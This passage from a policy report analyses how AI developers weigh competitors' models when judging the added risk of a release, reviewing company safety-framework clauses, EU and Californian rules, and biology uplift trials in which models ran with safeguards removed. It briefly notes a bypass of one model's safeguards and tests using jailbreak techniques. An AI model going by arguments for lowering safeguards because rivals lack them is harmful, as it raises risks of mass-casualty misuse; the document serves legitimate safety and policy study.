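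If developers measure uplift against competitors' models, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone. Parfit (1984) describes many situations with this structure in *Reasons and Persons*. In an overfished sea, for example, each fisherman may do better by catching more, but if they all catch more, they all do worse. Some of the solutions he lists are political, such as making the selfish choice impossible or penalizing it. Others depend on people changing their own behavior, such as by promising to hold back if the others make the same promise.

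The proposals for AI are mostly milder. Alaga and Chen want developers to specify which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry norm and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That would discourage undercutting, but the proposal doesn't cover the case where a newcomer ignores the promise and the norm falls. Tse and colleagues think a model that only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but they want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

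*marginal risk is bs* also mentions limiting how fast a developer may add risk, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. If the limit were 2 points a year for the whole industry, a developer would gain nothing by splitting a model into smaller releases. But the industry would have to agree on who gets to use the 2 points, which may be why nobody has proposed it.

### Arriving early

Sometimes the alternative isn't available yet, but the developer expects it to be soon. Suppose that a new capability would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.10% a year to 0.40% a year. A developer is ready to release it now, and a rival will release the same capability in four months whatever the first developer does. Releasing it now exposes the world to an extra 0.30 percentage points of yearly risk for a third of a year:

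(0.40 − 0.10) × 4/12 = 0.10 percentage points.

The developer counts this added risk only once, because the risk would have been 0.40% a year after four months anyway. With a baseline in which the capability never arrives, it would have counted 0.30 points every year, or about 1.5 points over five years. Credit for future availability therefore makes the estimated added risk fifteen times smaller.

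That is a large reduction, but 0.10 percentage points is still one chance in a thousand. If the attack would kill a million people, releasing the model four months early causes a thousand expected deaths. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much good the model would do in those four months. The calculation also covers only one capability. If ten capabilities each arrive four months early with similar effects, the total is about one percentage point.

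The result depends heavily on the rival's release date, which is hard to predict, as American officials found with the servers in 2002. If the rival is equally likely to take four months or two years, the average delay is 14 months and the early release adds 0.35 points. The rival may also be making the same calculation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take their competitors' expected systems into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

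The four-month delay is also more valuable if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose the capability carries a risk of 1.0% a year for the first four months after release, until people have repaired their systems, and 0.40% after that. If nobody prepares during the delay, the dangerous months come later, and releasing early still adds 0.10 points of risk. If defenders get private access during the delay and finish their repairs before the rival's release, the dangerous months never happen, so releasing early adds (1.0 − 0.10) × 4/12, or 0.30 points. A developer who plans to give defenders a head start should therefore claim less credit for a rival's coming release.

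### "Someone else will do it"

So far the question has been how much harm a release adds. But some people think a developer who helps cause a disaster has done wrong even if the disaster would have happened anyway. Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades, mostly with examples about guns, pollution and weapons factories.

Glover (1975) observes that most people are unwilling to take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But it is hard to refute if the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), which summarizes Glover's essay for students, gives the example of someone offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory who knows that another applicant will take it if they refuse. Glover defends the consequentialist answer that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but he thinks people often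 believe their acts make no difference when they do.

Glover's best-known example has a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers, each villager with a lunch of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take every lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, each of the ten developers in the table is responsible for its 1.5 points, even if no trial could detect them. The laboratory job is more like releasing an exact copy of a model that everyone already uses.

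Glover also describes spirals, in which a small act sets off larger effects. For example, voters abandon a party that is losing, so it loses more heavily the next time. Safeguards could decline in the same way, because each developer who drops them gives the others one more rival to cite as a reason to drop theirs.

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, considers a harder case. Two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made the victim worse off, given what the other did. Parfit had argued in his earlier book that they acted wrongly because together they harmed the victim, but in the 1988 draft he rejected this appeal to what people do together. He thought blame should depend on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both were simply attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each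 was wrong to agree, because agreeing made the other more likely to fire.

Parfit then turns to cases without an agreement, such as pollution already past the point where one more polluter matters. If holding back requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will also hold back, each person should do so. If it does require a sacrifice and the others are certain to continue, the sacrifice is pointless. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses an exchange about Parfit's first view, in which Frank Jackson argues against it and Ben Eggleston defends it.

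On Parfit's later view, a developer's excuse depends on how burdensome its safeguards are and how likely rivals are to follow its example. A developer has a fairly good excuse if its safeguards are burdensome and its rivals will never adopt them. But few developers can be certain that their rivals will never follow, since developers watch one another closely and sometimes copy each other's policies. The excuse is much worse if the safeguards impose little burden, or if the developer has told its rivals that it will drop its safeguards as soon as they drop theirs.

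Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and under that test both gunmen would escape responsibility. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, say that the test fails in such cases unless the court also considers whether an act would generally have been sufficient to cause the harm.

Williams and colleagues apply the problem to AI with an analogy about asbestos. A worker has jobs at five mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker at their mine would have made no difference, because the other four would still have caused the disease. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every owner liable anyway. Williams and colleagues think that AI companies could face similar liability. This applies particularly to a company that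 recognizes a risk, adds safeguards and then weakens them because a competitor has none, because it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

A developer could reply that a court decides who should pay after someone has been hurt, while a risk assessor tries to predict whether a safeguard will prevent an injury. Holding one mine owner liable doesn't show that protection at that mine would have saved the worker.

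But liability also affects what people do beforehand. If the excuse works for one owner, it works for all five, and none of them has a legal reason to pay for protection. If all five expect to be liable, they all have a reason to provide it, and the worker lives. The worker would survive even if one owner were abroad and ignored the court, because exposure at a single mine isn't enough to cause the disease. With AI, a single open-weight model from a developer beyond the court's reach might be enough to make the harm possible.

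## What company policies and laws allow

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add when a model has them. Some frameworks let the developer consider what other companies have released. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen published frameworks. At least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to risk relative to competitors' models, though some did so only implicitly.

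When a developer decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, it can count only the danger the model adds to what is already available. Or it can decide that the model needs safeguards, then treat a rival's model as a reason to relax them. Outsiders are much more likely to notice the second approach because it departs from a stated requirement, while a developer has nothing to explain if the model never reaches the threshold for safeguards.

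### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on April 15, 2025, uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, so an OpenAI model can reach the threshold even if other companies' chatbots already offer the same help.

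A rival can still affect which safeguards OpenAI requires. If another developer releases a model with High or "Critical" capability (the next level up) and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
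4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These are the most detailed conditions in any of the six companies' clauses, but they still allow a lot. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A change that made an attack with 200 deaths more likely could therefore satisfy the second condition.

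The fourth condition requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival, so the minimum standard falls if the rival weakens its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could go down to 45% and still meet the condition. If the rival then removed its safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet it. The second condition would have to prevent such reductions, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how many people would otherwise have used the rival's model.

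The clause also doesn't require the two models to be equally capable. OpenAI could in principle cite a rival's High model as grounds for lowering the safeguards on one of its own Critical models in the same field. It would probably find that this increased the risk, but export law rules out the equivalent step outright, because a finding of foreign availability doesn't cover more capable items.

OpenAI can also take availability into account without using this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence about those models' safeguards. The four conditions don't apply to this review, so the group could conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient given what is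 already on the market, without OpenAI lowering its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context, but it may redact or summarize it.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The document builds on OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework* and sorts models into risk tiers. The lowest tier for hacking includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources", but the document doesn't specify whether a downloadable model counts as such a resource. If it does, the baseline for hacking rises with every capable open-weight release, while the baseline for biological weapons stays at 2021.

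The newer document also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For example, a justification that relied on a rival's weak safeguards could lapse when the rival fixed them. OpenAI doesn't commit to including that condition, but its *Preparedness Framework* clause has no provision for expiry.

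On August 18, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds to a new model, Astra.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Even then, the company would act only in consultation with governments.

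Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 and kept the wider version in May 2025. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

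The words "about to" are the most doubtful part of Anthropic's clause, because they would have let the company lower its safeguards in response to a model that nobody had released yet. American officials acted on a similar expectation in 2002, about servers that mostly did not become available. The clause also set no minimum, so Anthropic could have matched the rival's safeguards or gone below them, whereas OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

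Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall risk is better than anything in OpenAI's clause. OpenAI has to announce that it has changed its safeguards, whereas Anthropic would have had to tell the public how dangerous the whole situation had become. Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation resembles the negotiations that follow a national security override, but an override keeps the control in place during the negotiations, while Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards before lobbying.

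In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't need an exception to forgo a safeguard that it only recommends industry-wide, so the policy's basic structure now depends partly on what competitors do.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework made no comparison with competitors. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google dropped that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about securing a model's weights against theft. The provision allows Google to adjust the recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models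 with weaker security, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Availability is a better argument for relaxing security than for relaxing refusals. People who can steal a model from Google are probably well informed and technically skilled, so they are likely to know about the alternatives and be able to run them. Among these people, *a*, the share who would otherwise use the existing model, should be close to 1. Google can also easily compare its security with that of an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights. Comparing it with another closed developer's security would be much harder, because companies keep many of their security arrangements confidential.

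### Meta

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without it. Taken literally, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would uniquely enable it, much as neither of Parfit's two gunmen made the victim worse off. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

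The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives availability much less weight. A model is now high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if another model could do the same. Meta must reduce that risk to moderate or lower before release. The old phrase remains in one part of the definition of critical risk, which covers models that would uniquely enable a scenario and whose risk Meta can't mitigate in the planned release. A rival's equivalent model might therefore move a Meta model from critical to high risk, but Meta's model would still need safeguards before release.

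Meta's framework also uses a pre-AI baseline. It covers a harm only if people could not cause it, at the same scale or cost, using existing tools without general-purpose AI. In its hacking scenarios, Meta similarly compares an attacker's costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

For each new model, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', tests them, and promises to publish their results beside the new model's. Readers can then see how much the new model adds, but Meta doesn't subtract the rivals' contribution when it sets the risk level.

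Meta also gives an example of a minimum standard that doesn't drop when a competitor's refusals get worse. On one set of questions about biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical techniques for getting around safeguards. The second threshold is low, since a model can meet it even if those techniques work on more than half of the questions. Meta can also change the tests as it revises the framework.

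### Microsoft and Amazon

Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft decides whether a model has a dangerous capability partly by considering the uplift it provides beyond "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. Each new open-weight release can therefore raise the level that a Microsoft model has to exceed to count as dangerous.

In its framework, also from February 2025, Amazon considers whether a model gives "material" uplift in weapons or hacking beyond publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Amazon doesn't specify whether a rival's chatbot counts as an existing tool.

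In the opening example, novices succeeded 5% of the time with the internet, 9% with the existing open-weight model and 10% with the new one. If internet access stands in for the tools of 2021, OpenAI would compare the new model's 10% with the 5% and find an uplift of five percentage points. Microsoft would compare it with the 9% and find an uplift of one point. Amazon could justify either figure. If the threshold were three points, the same results would require safeguards at OpenAI but not at Microsoft.

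### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers who sign it can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes a provision on "similarly safe or safer models". METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, based a template framework mainly on that chapter and used the same phrase as a heading next to the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

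Under this provision, a developer can compare its new model with a reference model that has already been judged acceptably safe. The developer has to know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known features that would increase the risk. The developer can then skip some of the assessment, such as independent outside evaluation. If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the developer has to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

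OpenAI's clause is almost the opposite. It applies when a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and such a model could not be a reference under the Code. The clause also lets OpenAI weaken its protections, while the Code reduces the testing a developer must do.

The Code is more lenient about security. Its sixth commitment requires developers to protect their models from theft, but it exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense if the stolen model would be worse than the downloadable one in every way that matters. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 also tied its limit to the best open-weight model, but it compared training operations instead of capabilities. The Code's exemption is still a problem if "capabilities" means general ability, because a model could be worse than the best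 downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, and a thief might want it for that reason.

Williams and colleagues read this exemption as permission to compare security risks with those of open models. They found it less clear whether a developer may also weaken its safety measures, such as refusals, because of a competitor.

### American state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form.

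That information must come from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model behind chatbots. A California developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival chatbot's answers. This stops developers from citing one another's models and keeps the baseline from rising with each release.

The exclusion also covers only information. If a published article explains how to grow a bacterium, a model that repeats its instructions would probably fall within the exclusion. But if a user sends the model photographs of a failed culture and the model diagnoses the problem, the article is no longer a source of similar information. A model that carries out a cyberattack itself does more than provide information, so the exclusion would not cover the attack even if every technique were in a textbook.

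But "publicly accessible" is a weak test of whether someone would have obtained the information anyway. A fact in an obscure dissertation is accessible to anyone, though most novices would never find it or know that it mattered. The law treats that fact as if everyone already had it, in effect assuming that *a* is 1. The requirement of a similar form helps a little, since a developer would struggle to argue that twenty scattered papers are similar to one clear set of instructions.

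New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have their own definitions, so a developer can't assume that California's exclusion applies under either law.

### The rules compared

The table covers the wording of each provision. "Not stated" means the provision does not address the subject, although the company may have other commitments on it.

| Provision | Baseline | Proof required | Must its use be public? | Floor | Expiry |
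|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, clause on lowering safeguards (April 2025) | Another developer's High or Critical model | Rigorous confirmation, and no meaningful increase in severe risk | Yes | More protective than the rival | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 clause (since replaced) | A developer that has passed a threshold, or is about to | Serious risk from the other developer, and a small increase from Anthropic | It must acknowledge the overall risk | None | Not stated |
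| Google DeepMind, security (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security | No meaningful difference in capabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, second version | The world without general-purpose AI | Tests and threat scenarios | Results published, with redactions | Risk reduced to moderate or lower | Report updated if circumstances change materially |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Current tools, including open-weight models | Overall assessment of uplift | Not stated | Not stated | Baseline moves with what is available |
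| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools | No material uplift | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU Code, similarly safe models | A model already judged safe | Test scores no higher, no known feature that adds risk | Not stated | The reference model must be safe | Ends if the reference loses its status |
| EU Code, security exemption | Any more capable downloadable model | Inferior capabilities | Not stated | None for security | Not stated |
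| California SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | Substantially similar form | Not stated | Applies only to information | Not stated |

### What export law adds

An exporter who claims foreign availability has to persuade the Commerce Department, and the Defense Department can dispute the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders approve or reject it, with oversight from a board committee. Everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI may ask outside experts for an opinion, but nobody has the job of arguing that a rival's model is less dangerous than it looks.

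Export regulations also list the kinds of evidence that officials find useful. The clauses in company policies have no such list, and Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks don't explain how a company would assess a competitor's model. The company would have to establish that the competitor's model had crossed a threshold, that the competitor's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningful risk.

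It is hard for a company to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well it is safeguarded. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it hadn't been able to determine whether its own model had crossed the capability threshold, and it would know far less about someone else's. A rival's published results may come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. The rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, or use different methods that work equally well. A company that overestimates the rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards could weaken its own protections when nothing equally dangerous is available. Competitors can reduce the uncertainty by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

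The alternative also has to be independent of whoever is making the claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses partly cover this, because they apply only when another developer has acted. Microsoft's wording doesn't exclude open-weight models that Microsoft itself has released. None of the clauses covers a rival that trained its model on answers from the claimant's model.

Export officials can restore a control if the foreign supply ends. Access to a dangerous capability through a closed AI model could easily end too, since Anthropic blocked a bypass of Fable's safeguards within weeks in June 2026. If OpenAI had lowered its own safeguards because of that bypass, Anthropic's fix would have removed the reason for doing so, but OpenAI's clause would not have required it to restore them. An expiry date for lowered safeguards matters less when the alternative is an open-weight model.

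The company clauses also lack a rule against raising risk through a series of small changes. OpenAI must check that each change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it doesn't have to add up the changes it has already made or those other companies have made for the same reason.

### Whether a company has used a clause

If OpenAI uses its clause, there should be a public record, because the company has to acknowledge the change. In its best-known decision under the framework in 2026, OpenAI instead concluded that a model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model, Astra, was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking, which means it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

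Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company also had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He gave this as a reason for urgency, but a company that wanted to relax its safeguards could use the same prediction to argue that holding back is pointless.

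Microsoft and Amazon could count a capability's existing availability in a model's favor without leaving a comparable record. If Microsoft finds that a model adds little beyond what the best open-weight model can do, it may never classify the model as having the dangerous capability. It would then have no safeguards to lower and no change to announce, and outsiders could learn the reason only if Microsoft published the comparison.

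## Trials and risk models that measure uplift from a baseline

Microsoft compares a new model with everything already available, while OpenAI, for biological weapons, compares it with the tools of 2021. Both comparisons require knowing how well people do with the model and without it. The most direct way to find out is an uplift trial, which works much like a drug trial.

### How an uplift trial works

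Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as students with no laboratory experience or biologists who have never worked on weapons. They randomly assign some to use AI models and the rest to a control group without them. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who used AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being better at looking things up.

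The trials use a substitute task, such as an exam, a written plan or laboratory practice, to avoid teaching participants to make a weapon. Researchers often also switch off the models' safeguards to see what a model would do for someone who had got past them.

If each participant either succeeds or fails, the researchers can subtract one group's success rate from the other's, or divide one by the other. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If participants write a plan, the researchers usually compare average scores or count serious mistakes.

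The tools available to the control group limit what the researchers can learn. In the opening example, a trial with an internet-only control group could measure the 5% and the 10%, but not the 9% for the existing open-weight model, however many people took part. The researchers would need another group using the existing model to measure the 9%.

RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind in 2024, using written tasks about planning biological attacks. Both compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant improvement. Chatbots were much weaker then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

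### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

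The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked their access to chatbots, AI summaries in search results and any means of asking other people for help. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

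Five people in the internet group finished the central tasks (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). The AI group did better at some of the earlier stages. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

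Some of the most useful findings are about the baseline. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. So people could already get a lot of practical laboratory help before chatbots existed, and if the control group had been given nothing, the researchers would have wrongly credited that help to AI.

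The AI group might have done better with more practice. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, and the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most planning, errors that novices would struggle to notice. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less.

### What a null result leaves open

It would be easy to summarize this trial by saying that AI gives novices no uplift in the laboratory. The confidence interval shows why that would be a mistake. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

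√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

−1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points.

The 5-point uplift over the internet in the opening example would fit the data from this trial.

The formula is only approximate when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two success rates with a more suitable method and got 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models could have made novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish.

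The trial was imprecise because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is more precise, but they chose the analysis after the trial, and the interval still includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect.

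The trial's results make a rise of 20 points or more, which the researchers had planned for, very unlikely. A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make this work easy for novices, but not as evidence of zero uplift. A rise of 5 points would still matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

### Biology problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with problems that people could solve at a computer. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They answered difficult questions or wrote code, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The control group could use the internet with AI search summaries turned off. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with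 it.

The researchers describe the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change in accuracy here. A 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%, so the AI users were about three and a half times as accurate. The exaggeration would be much greater on an easier test. If the control group had got half the answers right, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% for the AI group, or 1.6 times the accuracy.

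Novices with AI beat biology experts without it on three of the four question sets where the researchers could compare them. However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Only ten people answered the exam-style questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so a large number of answers came from a small and possibly unusual group.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group scored 0.53. They had given both groups the key published paper, and they suspect that AI would have helped more if participants had needed to find it themselves. The evidence for this is weak, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But if the researchers are right, a model gives much less uplift to someone who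 already knows where to find the information.

About 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The closed models of mid-2025 were therefore available in fact for these tasks under the export-law standard, regardless of their developers' usage policies.

The two trials are compatible. A correct answer is enough to succeed in an exam, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the procedure without contaminating the sample. A developer that tests only knowledge can therefore find a large uplift that mostly disappears in practical work. If the people of concern are trained scientists, who may need only the knowledge, a developer that relies on a laboratory trial of novices could make the opposite mistake and underestimate the uplift.

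### Anthropic's trials

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its Claude 4 models could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had published its own study the year before.

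Anthropic reported that people using its new models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures than people using the internet. This contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it used the internet as the baseline because it was the most easily accessible alternative, but for many people in 2025 that was probably another chatbot.

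Anthropic's later trial for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, included an earlier AI model. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

| Group | People | Average critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | Not stated |
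| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the internet group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working without a human participant.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more useful for judging availability, because that model was already on sale. People using the new model made 2.3 fewer critical mistakes than people using Opus 4.6, but that figure is not very precise. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and the groups were small, so a gap of about one mistake could easily come from something other than the model.

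Opus 4.6 is also one of Anthropic's own closed models, so Anthropic could block a user from both models at once. Opus 4.6 would not have been an independent source under export law either. A group using the best open-weight model would have provided more evidence of what an attacker could get without Anthropic. Adding this group would have taken perhaps ten more biologists, working 16 hours each.

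In another test, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to try to devise a credible catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. That is reassuring, but ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all such biologists could have produced such a plan, there would be about a 6% chance (0.75^10) that none of the ten would.

### Asking people what they could have done without it

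Anthropic's newest published exercises rely less on control groups. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes experts rating the model's uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biology experts gave it a median of 2, and those who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one equal or lower. These ratings can support the claim that Mythos 5.1 saves an expert meaningful time compared with pre-AI resources, or the claim that it adds nothing new when the baseline already includes Mythos 5.

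In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the other three. This is evidence that the model can partly make up for missing expertise, but no team worked without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

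Anthropic asked similar questions about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its finding that graders estimated it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Nobody tested these estimates by attempting the work. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and in another 14 of 16 said so. People who have just spent two days relying on a tool may find it hard to imagine managing without it.

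"Without Claude Mythos 5.2" is also ambiguous. It could mean without any AI, with Opus 5.5, or with a downloadable model such as Kimi K3. The 15 days might have shrunk to one or two if the graders had assumed people would switch to the next best model. Separately, Mowshowitz worries that this kind of exercise may not give advance warning of a model that finally overcomes the weaknesses of earlier ones.

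Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because it thinks the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It compares the model with an earlier one instead. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had found Mythos 5.1 to be only modestly ahead of Mythos 5. A series of comparisons like these could hide the risk creep described earlier.

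### What the comparison groups had

| Trial | Comparison group | Was there a group using earlier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | Internet with AI blocked | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | Internet with AI turned off | No |
| Anthropic, planning trial for Opus 4 | Basic internet | No |
| Anthropic, protocol trial for Mythos Preview | Internet, and separately Opus 4.6 | Yes, its own closed model |
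| Anthropic, exercises for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | None without AI reported | Ratings compared with earlier models |

None of these trials included a group using another developer's open-weight model, so they can show that AI helps, but not whether withholding one particular model would deprive anyone of that help.

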